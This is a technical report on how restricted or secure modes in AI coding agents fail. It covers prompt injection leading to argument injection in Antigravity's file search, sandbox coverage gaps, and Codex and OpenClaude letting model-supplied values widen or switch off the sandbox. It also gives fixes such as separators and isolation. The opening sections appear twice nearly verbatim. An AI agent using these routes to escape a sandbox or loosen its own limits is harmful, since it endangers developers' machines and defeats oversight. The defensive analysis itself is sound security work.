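# How secure modes in AI coding agents fail when tool-call inputs are not checked

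## How a coding agent runs a tool call, and what a restricted mode limits

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads and edits a project's files, runs tests and looks things up on the web, while a developer sets the task and checks the result. Well-known examples include Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Cursor (Anysphere's code editor) and Antigravity (Google). The model only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives a value for each of the tool's parameters. An ordinary program on the developer's machine then carries out the request.

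Most agents also offer a setting that limits what their tool calls may do. Vendors use names such as secure, strict, sandboxed or read-only, and this report calls all of them *restricted mode*. A restricted mode should work even when someone has misled the model, because ordinary software outside the model enforces the limits. Whether it does work usually depends on which tool calls are checked, which of their values the check covers, and whether the program that finally receives those values interprets them the same way the check did.

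### One file search, step by step

Engineers call the program around the model the *harness*. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model, including the loop, the tools and the safety controls.

When a developer asks where a project defines a function named `parse_date`, the harness sends the model the question and a system prompt that describes the available tools. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model returns either a final answer or a tool call, and the harness runs each call and adds the result to the model's input, until the model has finished. Here the model would probably first request a file search, which does nothing on the machine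 until the harness runs it. The request would contain three values: the pattern `parse_date`, the folder `src` and the file type `py`.

The harness can now validate the parameters by checking that the pattern is text and that no value contains a character that a legitimate value would never contain. Anthropic documents that Claude Code's tool for finding files by name returns an error when a pattern or path includes a null byte, a character that some programs treat as the end of a text. The harness can also compare the folder with the *workspace*, the project folder in which the agent may work.

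The harness may then check the call against an *allowlist*, which names what may run without asking, or a *denylist*, which names what may never run. Claude Code has both, plus a list of calls that always require the developer's approval. According to Anthropic, it checks the deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. If no rule matches, the harness can show the call to the developer and wait for approval. The search for `parse_date` would not need approval, because Anthropic says Claude Code allows file reads inside the working directories without a rule.

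A search program starts only at this point. It is often ripgrep, a fast text-search tool that Claude Code's Grep tool uses and that Barbaste and colleagues count among the field's standard search methods. The harness passes the three values to ripgrep as command-line arguments. Ripgrep opens the files and prints the matching lines, which the harness returns to the model.

A coding agent can also run tools in a *sandbox*, a set of limits on files, network and processes that the operating system enforces on a running program. The earlier checks judge a description of an action before it happens, but the sandbox restricts the action itself, so it can stop a write outside the workspace even if the harness misjudged the request. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code likewise explains that permission rules run inside the Claude Code process before the tool starts, while the kernel,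 the core of the operating system, enforces the sandbox whatever the command does.

Four mechanisms do most of this work:

- Seatbelt, on macOS, runs a command under a profile that constrains the command and every process it starts; it dates from 2007 and has been deprecated since 2016, though Cursor points out that Chrome still depends on it.
- Landlock is a Linux kernel feature through which a program gives up access to parts of the file system, for itself and its child processes.
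- Bubblewrap is a Linux tool that starts a program in a separate environment containing only the files and connections its launcher put there.
- Seccomp, which usually accompanies one of the other two on Linux, blocks selected requests from a program to the kernel.

On macOS and Linux, Claude Code leaves its Grep tool out of the default set, so the model runs the same search by writing a `grep` command for Bash, the general command line. This affects checking because the harness has to parse the command, which is a single string, to find the pattern and the folder. A *native tool*, meaning one built into the harness for a single job, has a separate field for each value. Claude Code keeps a built-in set of commands it treats as read-only, including `grep`, and normally runs them without a permission prompt.

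Shell commands and native tools are also subject to different limits. Anthropic states that Claude Code's sandbox, when it is on, covers shell commands but not the native file tools. A rule against reading a certain file applies to the native tools, but not to a command-line search that covers the file without naming it. The harness's own checks are the only defence when a native tool runs outside the sandbox, which is why it mattered so much that Antigravity's Secure Mode never checked one file-search parameter.

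### Why parameter values are untrusted

The values in a tool call can be untrustworthy even when the developer is honest and the model is working in the developer's interest, because they can come from other people. Suppose the search turns up a line in the project's README file stating that the settings are in `config/app.toml`, and the model's next call opens that file. That path came from whoever wrote the README, not from anything the developer typed. This is normal, and an agent that could not pick up a path from a README would be of little use. Still, anyone who can put text in front of the model has some influence over its next tool call, including contributors to outside libraries, people who write web pages and strangers who comment on a bug report.

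*Prompt injection* is the hostile use of this influence, in which the model takes text in a file, web page or message for an instruction. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, list web pages, PDFs, code comments, README files and package metadata as places to hide such text. They regard the weakness as structural, because language models cannot perfectly separate instructions from data. Choi and colleagues give a more exact definition. Let *I* be the agent's instructions, *D* the data it has retrieved, and *A* text that an outsider has planted in *D*. The injection succeeds when the model, given *I* and the contaminated *D*, produces almost the same output as if *A* had been part of *I*. Conventional software is built to keep code and data apart, but no such boundary is enforced in the text an agent's model works from.

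In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) built a minimal agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools, including a shell and a tool for web requests, and had it work on files that contained planted instructions. Without any protection, the agent took actions beyond its task in nine out of ten runs. With only ten runs, the true rate for this set-up could be anywhere from just above half to nearly 100%. The agent also lacked the defences of a commercial product, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

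At the opposite end, Choi and colleagues found that, against the best defences they tested, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while planted text that posed as trusted data and contained no instructions succeeded in up to 50%. I would not average any of these figures.

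## How a coding agent runs a tool call, and what a restricted mode limits

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. A developer sets the task and checks the result, while the agent reads and edits the project's files, runs tests and looks things up on the web. Well-known examples include Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Cursor (Anysphere) and Antigravity (Google). The model only produces text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives a value for each of the tool's parameters. An ordinary program on the developer's machine then carries out the request.

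Most agents also offer a setting that limits what their tool calls may do. Vendors use names such as secure, strict, sandboxed or read-only, but this report uses *restricted mode* for all of them. A restricted mode should hold even when someone has misled the model, because ordinary software outside the model enforces the limits. Whether it does hold usually depends on which tool calls are checked, which of their values the check covers, and whether the program that finally receives those values interprets them the same way the check did.

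### One file search, step by step

Engineers call the program around the model the *harness*. A source-code study of eleven coding agents, *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model, including the loop, the tools and the safety controls.

Suppose a developer asks where a project defines a function named `parse_date`. The harness sends the model the question and a system prompt describing the available tools. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model returns either a final answer or a tool call, the harness runs the call and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. In this example, before anything runs on the machine, the model would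 probably return a call for a file search with three values: the pattern `parse_date`, the folder `src` and the file type `py`.

The harness can now validate the parameters by checking that the pattern is text and that no value contains a character that legitimate values never contain. For instance, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's tool for finding files by name returns an error when a pattern or path includes a null byte, a character that some programs treat as the end of a text. The harness can also compare the folder with the *workspace*, the project folder in which the agent may work.

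The harness then checks the call against its lists. An *allowlist* contains calls that may run without asking the developer, and a *denylist* contains calls that may never run. Claude Code has both, plus a list of calls it must always ask the developer about. According to Anthropic, it checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If no rule matches, the harness can show the call to the developer and wait for approval. The search for `parse_date` would not need the developer's approval, because Anthropic says Claude Code allows file reads inside the working directories without any rule.

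A search program starts only at this point. It is often ripgrep, a fast text-search tool that underlies Claude Code's Grep tool. Barbaste and colleagues count ripgrep among the field's usual search methods. The harness passes the three values to ripgrep as command-line arguments, ripgrep opens the files and prints the matching lines, and the harness returns them to the model.

A *sandbox* can add another check beneath these. It is a set of limits on files, network and processes that the operating system enforces on a running program. The earlier checks all examine a description of an action before it happens, while the sandbox constrains the action itself, so it can stop a write outside the workspace even if the harness wrongly allowed the request. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code likewise distinguishes permission rules, which run inside the Claude Code process before the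 tool starts, from the sandbox, which the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces whatever the command does.

On macOS, the usual mechanism is Seatbelt, which runs a command under a profile that restricts the command and every process it starts. Seatbelt dates from 2007 and has been considered deprecated since 2016, though Cursor points out that Chrome still depends on it. Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program give up access to parts of the file system for itself and its child processes. Bubblewrap, also for Linux, starts a program in a separate environment with only the files and connections its launcher provides. Vendors often add seccomp, a Linux filter that blocks selected requests from a program to the kernel.

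On macOS and Linux, Claude Code leaves its Grep tool out of the default set, and the model runs the same search by writing a `grep` command for Bash, the general command line. To check that command, the harness has to split a single string into its parts, whereas a *native tool*, meaning one built into the harness for a single job, has separate fields for values such as the pattern and the folder. Claude Code has a built-in set of commands it treats as read-only, including `grep`, and normally runs them without a permission prompt.

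Shell commands and native tools are also subject to different limits. Anthropic states that Claude Code's sandbox, when it is on, covers shell commands but not the native file tools. A rule against reading a certain file applies to the native tools but does not block a command-line search that covers the file without naming it. When a native tool runs outside the sandbox, the harness's own checks are the only defence, so it mattered that Antigravity's Secure Mode never checked one file-search parameter.

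### Why parameter values are untrusted

Even when the developer is honest, the values in a tool call can come from text that someone else wrote. Suppose the search turns up a line in the project's README file that gives the location of the settings as `config/app.toml`, and the model's next call opens that file. The path came from whoever wrote the README, not from the developer. This is normal, and an agent that could not pick up a path from a README would be of little use. But it also gives anyone who can put text in front of the model some influence over its next tool call, including contributors to outside libraries, people who write web pages and strangers who comment on a bug report.

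*Prompt injection* is an attack in which the model takes text in a file, web page or message for an instruction. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, list web pages, PDFs, code comments, README files and package metadata as hiding places for such text. They consider the weakness structural because language models cannot perfectly separate instructions from data. The text an agent's model works from has no enforced boundary like the one between code and data in conventional software. Choi and colleagues define a successful injection more exactly. Let *I* be the agent's instructions, *D* the data it has retrieved, and *A* text that an outsider has planted in *D*. The injection succeeds when the model, given *I* and the contaminated *D*, produces almost the same output as if *A* had been part of *I*.

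Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, built a minimal agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools, including a shell and a web request tool, and gave it repository files containing planted instructions. Without any protection, the agent took actions beyond its task in nine of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate for this set-up could be anywhere from just above half to nearly 100%. The agent also lacked the defences of a commercial product, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

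Choi and colleagues tested well-defended agents in general, not only coding agents. Against the best defences, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts. Planted text that posed as trusted *data* succeeded in up to 50%. These rates differ so much that no single one is much use to the designer of a restricted mode, who is better off assuming that a hostile value will eventually arrive.

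Asking the developer for approval is only a partial remedy. Huang and colleagues describe click fatigue, in which a user who faces a long queue of edits starts approving them in batches and can let a bad command through with the rest. Approval also works only if the dialog shows what will happen, and in the GhostApproval flaws it showed the wrong file.

### Links, options and parsers

Different paths can lead to the same file. A *symbolic link* is a file system entry that points to another location. If a project has a link `docs/current` that points to `docs/v3`, a program that opens `docs/current/index.md` gets `docs/v3/index.md`. Two dots in a path mean the parent folder, so `docs/../README.md` is the same as `README.md`. The *canonical path* is the path after the system has resolved all links and relative parts. A check that compares only the text of a path can approve one that appears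 to be inside the workspace when the file is elsewhere.

Claude Code tests both the path the model requested and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, and a deny rule applies if either does. Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule written for a linked folder, such as `/etc` on macOS, which links to `/private/etc`, did not apply to requests that used the folder's real location. A link can also change between the check and the use, so when a file tool opens an approved file, Claude Code confirms that the path still leads to the same place as when it was approved.

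*Argument injection* happens when a program reads a value meant as data as one of its own options. Suppose a developer asks where the documentation mentions `--help`. If the harness puts that text straight after the search program's name, the program prints its usage instructions instead of searching. The usual fix is to put a marker before the text, which tells most command-line tools to treat everything after it as data. In this example only the search fails, but some programs have options that write files or start other programs. Wildcards can cause the same confusion, because the shell replaces an unquoted `*` with file names, and a file name can look like an option. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval when an otherwise read-only command contains an unquoted wildcard and runs a program with options that can write files or start other programs.

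A *parser mismatch* occurs when a check and the program that runs after it interpret the same text differently. For example, a check may treat `meeting notes.txt` as one file, while the shell splits the unquoted name at the space and passes on two names. The command that runs is then not the one the check approved. The same problem arises with whole commands, because a single line can chain several of them. Claude Code recognises seven separators between commands and requires each part to qualify on its own.

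No harness can parse every command, so it needs a policy for those it cannot parse. Claude Code prompts the developer, as it does for any command longer than 10,000 characters. Recent versions of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, block a Bash or PowerShell command that they cannot parse well enough to check, and prompt the agent to rewrite it. Blocking seems better for a restricted mode, because a command too complex for the harness to parse is unlikely to be clear to a tired developer.

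### What the vendors promise

The four products differ in what they restrict before the user changes any setting.

| Product and mode | Operating-system sandbox | Main cases that need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Off by default; covers shell commands | File edits; most shell commands outside the read-only set; reads by native tools outside the working directories |
| Codex, Auto preset | On, with network access off | Edits outside the workspace; commands that need the network |
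| Cursor, Auto-review | On for shell commands that can run in it | Calls that a reviewing model has blocked and the agent still wants to make |
| Antigravity | Off by default at launch; covers terminal commands | Depends on the policy the user picks |

Claude Code's sandbox is optional, and Anthropic says it does not cover native file and web tools, hooks (the user's own scripts that run at set moments) or local *MCP servers* (programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard). If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set it to quit instead. The model may also request to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. A setting called strict sandbox mode turns off that retry, but commands the user has expressly excluded still run outside. Anthropic also says that a deny rule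 for a shell command covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program.

Codex has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, it runs locally in a sandbox that limits writes to the workspace and blocks network access, with an approval policy for actions outside those limits. Inside the workspace, Codex keeps a few folders read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's version history, and `.codex`, which holds its own settings. Otherwise, the agent could loosen its own limits by editing its settings. In read-only mode, Codex can read files and answer questions, but needs approval to edit, run commands or use the network. Some calls to outside tools also need approval even though they are not shell commands, but this depends partly on whether the tool's own description labels it as destructive.

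Cursor made Auto-review its recommended default in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, allowlisted calls run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox where possible, and a small model reviews the remaining shell commands, web fetches and MCP calls. On Linux the sandbox uses Landlock, with bubblewrap as the fallback. Reads are much less restricted than writes. By default the agent may read files outside the workspace without asking, and a mode that confines reads to the workspace has existed only since October 2026. Cursor acknowledges that the reviewing model can make mistakes. According to a change log in Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), Cursor revised its documentation in June to describe allowlists and the reviewing model as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries.

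Antigravity's promises are less clear. *Google Antigravity*, a third-party guide that reproduces the setup choices from Google's tutorial, lists two properties of Secure mode, "restricted external access" for the terminal and "enhanced security controls" for code review. Neither phrase specifies which tools the mode covers. The terminal sandbox is a separate setting. When the sandbox was new, it was off by default and worked only on macOS, through Seatbelt, according to Google documentation quoted by the blogger DeepakNess. DeepakNess soon turned it off, annoyed by repeated requests to run a command with administrator rights. A video review transcribed by FindTube describes a strict mode that requires human review of all agent actions, which would cover far more than a sandbox for terminal commands.

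### How a flaw becomes public

Most security researchers who find a gap between such a promise and a product's behaviour follow *coordinated disclosure*. They report the flaw privately to the vendor and withhold the details while the vendor reproduces it and prepares a fix, often with an agreed deadline. Once users can install the fix, the vendor or the researchers publish an advisory naming the affected versions and the remedy. The flaw may also receive a *CVE*, a public identifier for one security flaw in one product. Docker gives the example of CVE-2026-22708, a flaw in Cursor's allowlist mode that the firm Pillar Security disclosed in January 2026. Some vendors also pay the finder a bounty. The process can stall at any stage, and a vendor may decide that the reported behaviour falls outside what its product promises to prevent, in which case there may be no fix, CVE or payment. Choi and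 colleagues reported their findings to four vendors before submitting their paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser's maker had not replied when they wrote.

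## Google Antigravity: a file-search parameter that Secure Mode never checked

In January 2026 the firm Pillar Security told Google that a misled agent could use Antigravity's file search to start other programs on the developer's computer, even with Secure Mode, the product's strictest setting, turned on. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, published the details in April, after Google had marked the flaw as fixed. (RCE stands for remote code execution, an outsider's ability to run programs on someone else's machine.)

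The vulnerability combined two faults in different parts of the harness. Antigravity passed the search text to an outside program in a way that let the program treat it as an option, and Secure Mode applied its limits only to shell commands, so the file search ran without them. If Antigravity had passed the text safely, the tool would only have run a search, even without those limits. The sandbox might also have contained the damage if Secure Mode had covered file searches.

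### How search text became an option

The tool, `find_by_name`, looks for files and folders by name. It has seven parameters, including `Pattern` (the name to look for), the folder to search and the maximum depth. The harness runs the search with fd, a command-line program for finding files. `Pattern` accepts any text, which makes it easier to abuse than a parameter that accepts only a number or a true-or-false value. Antigravity passed that text to fd without checking it.

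That left the tool open to argument injection, because command-line programs by convention treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option. Suppose a developer wants to know where the folder `src` mentions the text `--count`. A harness that uses ripgrep, the text-search program from the earlier example, could build either of these commands:

```
rg --count src
rg -- --count src
```

Ripgrep has an option named `--count`, which prints the number of matching lines in each file instead of the lines themselves. In the first command, ripgrep reads `--count` as this option and uses the next argument, `src`, as the text to search for. When typed at a terminal, the command counts the lines that contain "src" in the current folder, which is harmless but not what the developer wanted. In the second command, the bare `--` marks the end of the options, so ripgrep searches the folder `src` for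 `--count`, as the developer intended.

Quotation marks would not have the same effect, because the shell removes them before ripgrep receives the argument. Starting ripgrep directly, without a shell, stops a value from chaining a second command onto the first, but ripgrep still treats a value with a leading hyphen as an option.

Lisichkin traces the Antigravity flaw to two omissions: the harness did not validate the search pattern, and it did not put `--` before it. Adding the `--` separator seems the better fix. Hyphens are legitimate in file names, so validation would have to reject only patterns that start with one, and the tool then could not search for a file named `-draft.txt`. With the separator, that search works, and the harness's developers don't have to keep a list of fd's dangerous options and update it with each release.

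The `--` separator does not cover every parameter, though. If the model chooses a file type, the harness has to attach that value to an option, as in `--type=py`, and the usual precaution is to send the option and its value as a single argument. Some programs do not recognise `--`. The separator also does not restrict which folder a request can name, so a separate path check is needed to confirm that the folder is inside the workspace.

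One of fd's options runs another program on the files it finds, which is useful for tasks like converting a folder of images. In Lisichkin's demonstration, a file search opened the calculator on a Mac.

On its own, that gave an outsider limited control, because the injected text could not carry detailed instructions for the program it started. But Antigravity's agent could also create files in the workspace without asking, which removed most of that limit. An attacker who misled the model could influence both the search and the contents of the files it found. Each permission is reasonable for a coding agent, and a reviewer who considered them separately would probably have approved both.

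### Why Secure Mode did not apply

According to Lisichkin, Secure Mode restricts network access, prevents writes outside the workspace and runs all command operations in a sandbox. Lisichkin tested the flaw in Antigravity's most restrictive configuration, with Secure Mode on and automatic command execution off. The search still ran without approval and outside the sandbox.

Secure Mode did not check `find_by_name` calls because Antigravity classified `find_by_name` as a native tool and ran it directly, before Secure Mode evaluated commands. But the tool worked by starting an outside program with a command line, much as the terminal tool would have. The harness chose its checks by the tool's name, even though both tools had the same kind of effect on the machine.

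Google's documentation has the same division. *Agent Modes / Settings* ties the approval policy, the allowlist and the denylist to the tool that generates terminal commands. On Unix systems, a list entry matches any command that begins with the same words, so `ls docs` also matches `ls docs -l`. If a developer had put fd on the denylist, the agent's file search would presumably still have used it. A separate setting controls whether the agent may view and edit files outside the workspace, but a search with a hostile pattern can name a folder inside the workspace.

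Other products also apply their limits to particular tools. Cursor's *Agent Security* states that reading files and searching code do not require approval. In the code editor Zed, the sandbox has been on by default since release 1.14 and covers the agent's terminal and fetch tools. Claude Code's sandbox likewise does not cover the native file tools.

Harnesses have a practical reason to trust searches, since an agent may run dozens of them in a single task and no developer would approve each one. But that trust is justified only if the search tool does nothing except search, which is easier to guarantee when the harness reads the files with its own code than when it starts a general-purpose program with dozens of options. It would be safer to apply Secure Mode's restrictions whenever the harness starts a process, regardless of which tool the process is for.

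### Google's response

Pillar reported the flaw through Google's reward programme for AI vulnerabilities on 7 January 2026, and Google acknowledged the report the same day. Google accepted it on 24 January and filed an internal bug with the product team. It marked the issue as fixed on 28 February, 52 days after the report, and awarded a bounty on 26 March. Pillar published the details on 20 April, so users had more than seven weeks to update first. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* dates the report to 6 January, but Pillar's timeline gives 7 January.

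Neither CyberScoop nor The Hacker News quotes Google, and Lisichkin's post gives no CVE, fixed version number or description of the change. It is therefore unclear whether Google only corrected the handling of `Pattern` or also applied Secure Mode's limits to native tools. The narrower fix would leave any other unchecked parameter exposed.

In November 2025, the developer Simon Willison noted that Google's page for Antigravity bug reports listed code execution through prompt injection of the browser agent as a known issue, which made it ineligible for a reward. Pillar's demonstration also began with prompt injection, but Google paid a bounty for it, probably because Google saw the flaw as a defect in its own harness that it could repair without making the model harder to mislead.

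Google's later documentation describes the sandbox more broadly. When the terminal sandbox was new, the documentation that DeepakNess quoted said the sandbox isolated "terminal commands executed by the Agent". As of November 2026, Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*, written for administrators of company accounts, describes a Sandbox mode that restricts "agent tools". These could include native file search, but the page does not list them. By default, Sandbox mode is off and terminal commands run without approval. Google recommends turning the sandbox on for projects that involve untrusted code, dependencies or web content, as most software projects do.

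### Secure Mode or Strict Mode?

The Hacker News reported the same flaw as a bypass of "Strict Mode", which it described as having the three properties that Lisichkin attributes to Secure Mode. CyberScoop used Pillar's term, "Secure Mode". Readers checking whether the flaw affected their own configuration could easily conclude that there were two settings.

Secure Mode and Strict Mode were almost certainly the same mode. The third-party guide *Google Antigravity* lists "Secure mode" among the presets offered to new users during installation, while users found a switch labelled Strict Mode in the settings. One user traced failures of sandboxed terminal commands to that switch in *[BUG] Windows*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

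The terminal sandbox had its own switch. In another forum thread, *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a user listed their settings with strict mode off and the terminal sandbox on. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1*, describes the same combination as Secure Mode off and the terminal sandbox on, so "strict mode" and "Secure Mode" seem to refer to the same setting.

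The labels had changed again by version 2.0.3, when the setting was called Agent Security and its options were full access, sandboxed and strict. Users in the forum thread *Antigravity 2.0.3* complained that their choice kept reverting to full access, but one of them found that the application had saved the choice and was displaying it wrongly. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* refers to an "agent security mode" among the advanced settings.

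A reply to Erick_Joseph in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* says that strict mode in version 2.1.1, released on 22 June 2026, also requires confirmation before the agent touches sensitive folders such as `.vscode`, which holds editor settings. This extends strict mode beyond terminal commands to at least some file access.

### An audit had already described the fault

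Trail of Bits published *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* in October 2025, a month before Google released Antigravity. The security firm had audited three popular agents, which it did not name because disclosure to the vendors was still under way. In each one, the firm used a single prompt to run a program of its choice without the developer's approval.

The first agent had a long allowlist of shell commands, including one for running unit tests. The harness approved that command by name without checking its options, one of which starts another program. The second agent had a shorter allowlist and stricter checks. A filter blocked options well known for running programs, and the agent needed approval to create files. The auditors still found two approved commands whose options the filter did not restrict.

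The third agent had no such list for its file-search tool. Its model called a separate handler for each job, and each handler checked the model's values and then built the command itself. Trail of Bits calls this the facade pattern. But the file-search handler appended the model's search text directly to an fd command without a separator before it. Pillar later reported the same omission in Antigravity, whose file-search tool also ran fd. Anyone who had read the audit could have found the Antigravity flaw by checking how that tool called fd.

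Trail of Bits ranks the available defences, with sandboxes first, validating handlers second and lists of safe commands last.

Command lists come last because you can tell little about what a command will do from its name. Common utilities have hundreds of options between them. Blocking all options would make the commands useless, and blocking only the dangerous ones requires complete knowledge of every program on the list. Claude Code's list of read-only commands had the same weakness, since some of them could run other commands. The separator helps little here because the model writes the whole command, including the options, and the harness cannot tell which parts the developer would regard as data.

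A handler can tell, because each value arrives in its own field. Trail of Bits gives a safe way to build a ripgrep search:

```
["rg", "-C", "4", "--trim", "--color=never", "--heading", "-F", "--", user_input, "."]
```

The harness writes every option itself. The options set four lines of context around each match, trimmed lines, no colour codes and results grouped by file, and `-F` makes ripgrep look for the exact text instead of interpreting it as a search expression. The separator comes next, followed by the model's text and a dot for the current folder. The model controls only one item in the list, and ripgrep can treat that item only as text to search for. Trail of Bits also advises developers to start the program without a shell, which this list form allows.

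A sandbox ranks above both because it limits the program after it has started, whatever options it received. Trail of Bits mentions containers, WebAssembly (a format for running code in an isolated environment) and the operating-system mechanisms that Codex uses. The firm concedes that sandbox permissions are hard to get right because the agent still needs to do its work. It also recommends logging every command and bringing the user back in when a series of tool calls looks suspicious. Checking the series addresses the problem with file creation in Antigravity, where no single call had to look wrong.

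Developers can safely test their own handlers for this fault. Trail of Bits suggests asking the agent to search for `--help` and show the exact output. If the search program prints its usage instructions instead of searching, the handler has the fault. A vendor could run this test on every text parameter before each release.

### Is sanitising the input enough?

Lisichkin concludes that the industry must move "beyond sanitization-based controls toward execution isolation". The Antigravity flaw is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because Antigravity did not sanitise the search text at all. Both of the root causes that Lisichkin names are failures of input handling, and two extra characters in front of the search text would have kept fd from reading it as an option.

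The word also covers two different techniques. A filter is meant to block dangerous values. The second agent in the audit shows how this can fail, because its developers had blocked only the options they knew about. A separator doesn't depend on knowing which values are dangerous, because it fixes the role of a value whatever the value contains. Trail of Bits compares filtering to whack-a-mole and recommends that handlers *always* use separators.

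The better argument for isolation is that developers can miss a parameter. Suppose an agent has 50 text parameters that are passed to external programs, and its developers have a 1% chance of mishandling each one, independently of the rest. The chance that they mishandle at least one is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a vendor with careful engineers can still ship a flaw like this one. Sandboxing every program the harness starts would limit the damage from whichever parameter they missed.

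The sandbox would have to cover every tool, however. Antigravity already had a sandbox, but the file search ran outside it, so a stronger sandbox for terminal commands would not have helped. The sandbox also has to be hard to escape. In July 2026 Lisichkin reported that an agent could get out of Antigravity's terminal sandbox on macOS because it allowed every operation that its rules did not expressly forbid.

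Even a well-built sandbox has to let the agent change files in the workspace, so a search that started other programs could still damage the project. Pillar's later work on Secure Mode concerned permitted files that other programs run afterwards. Lisichkin is right that a vendor should not rely on sanitising alone, but a sandboxed agent still needs the separator. Trail of Bits presents validating handlers as the choice for developers who cannot use a sandbox. Adding the separator takes almost no effort, so it makes more sense to use it together with a sandbox.

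Isolation can also cause practical problems. After one update, Antigravity tried to run terminal commands on Windows through `sandbox-exec`, a program that exists only on macOS, and every command failed. Linux users had the same problem. In *[BUG] Windows*, the user who first reported the problem got commands working again by disabling shell integration, after which the agent stopped using the sandbox wrapper.

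On macOS, the sandbox denied access to everything listed in a project's `.gitignore`, a file that tells the version-control program Git what to leave out. Developers often list files containing passwords there, which is presumably why Google chose the rule, but they also list the installed packages the project needs to run. *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)* describes a user's workaround of disabling the `.gitignore` entries between commits, which left the sandbox on but removed its protection for those files.

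## Codex, OpenClaude and Claude Code: inputs that could change the restrictions themselves

Antigravity's file search escaped the sandbox because the sandbox did not cover it. A sandbox that covers the right tool can still fail, because the operating system enforces whatever limits the harness sets. If the harness bases those limits on a value from the model, or from any other source that should not control them, an outsider may be able to widen them.

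Codex set the sandbox's writable folder using a path the model had chosen. OpenClaude let the model switch off the sandbox through a tool parameter, and Claude Code let services whose only role was to answer its permission prompts delete the developer's rules. All three broke the principle that a harness must not derive its policy from untrusted input. The model's choice of what to attempt should not affect what the harness permits.

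### Codex: the working directory set the sandbox's limits

Every command runs in a working directory, the folder from which it resolves relative paths. A coding agent has to choose this folder for each command. Suppose a developer starts a session in `shop`, a project whose website is in `shop/web`. The model would normally name `shop/web` as the working directory to run the website's tests.

Codex's command-line program, Codex CLI, used the working directory the model supplied to configure the sandbox. Miggo's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), a machine-written analysis of the public patch, traces the variable `cwd` both to the code that started a command and to the code that listed the folders the command could write to. On both macOS and Linux, if the model named a folder outside the project, the sandbox made that folder writable.

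In the `shop` example, the bug would have made the limits too narrow. The tests could have written to `shop/web` but probably not to `shop/reports`. A developer who ran into this would have had little reason to suspect that the same sandbox could also be too loose.

According to *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the flaw affected Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 and let a command write files and run programs wherever the Codex process had permission. The block on network access still held, presumably because it did not depend on the working directory. A sandboxed command therefore could not send a stolen file directly to an outside server, but it could change files that other programs would later use without a sandbox.

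Version 0.39.0 uses two variables. `command_cwd` is the folder where the command runs, and the model may still choose it. `sandbox_policy_cwd` sets the limits, and Codex takes it from the canonical path of the folder where the developer started the session. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-59532*, which is also AI-generated, describes the same separation. With the fix, the website's tests run in `shop/web` and can write anywhere in `shop`. Starting a command in a folder outside `shop` does not let it write there.

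OpenAI's fix keeps the model's path and the sandbox's boundary in separate variables, so a mistake in handling the path cannot move the boundary. NVD classifies the flaw as improper input validation, which suggests the alternative of keeping a single variable and rejecting any path outside the workspace. That check would have had to resolve every link correctly. The separation is also simple to regression-test, because the list of writable folders should stay the same within a session, whatever working directory the call specifies.

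OpenAI's advisory of 19 September 2025, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), credited Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with reporting the flaw. It told users of the Codex editor extension to install version 0.4.12, so updating the command-line program alone was not enough for them.

### OpenClaude: the model could switch the sandbox off

OpenClaude is an open-source coding agent that works with cloud and local models. Its Bash tool had a parameter called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. According to MITRE's *OpenClaude* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-42074, this parameter was part of the tool's *input schema*, which describes the values a model can supply in a call. The model could therefore use any call to the tool to request running a command outside the sandbox, and the default settings allowed it.

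The project's own advisory, which Miggo reprints, traces the flaw to the function that decided whether to use the sandbox. For an ordinary command that the user had not excluded from the sandbox, its logic was:

S = E ∧ ¬(D ∧ A)

Here S means that the command runs in the sandbox, E that the user has turned the sandbox on, D that the model has set the parameter, and A that the settings allow unsandboxed commands. A was true by default. When E and A are both true, S = ¬D, so the model's parameter alone determines whether the command runs in the sandbox. When A is false, S = E and the parameter has no effect.

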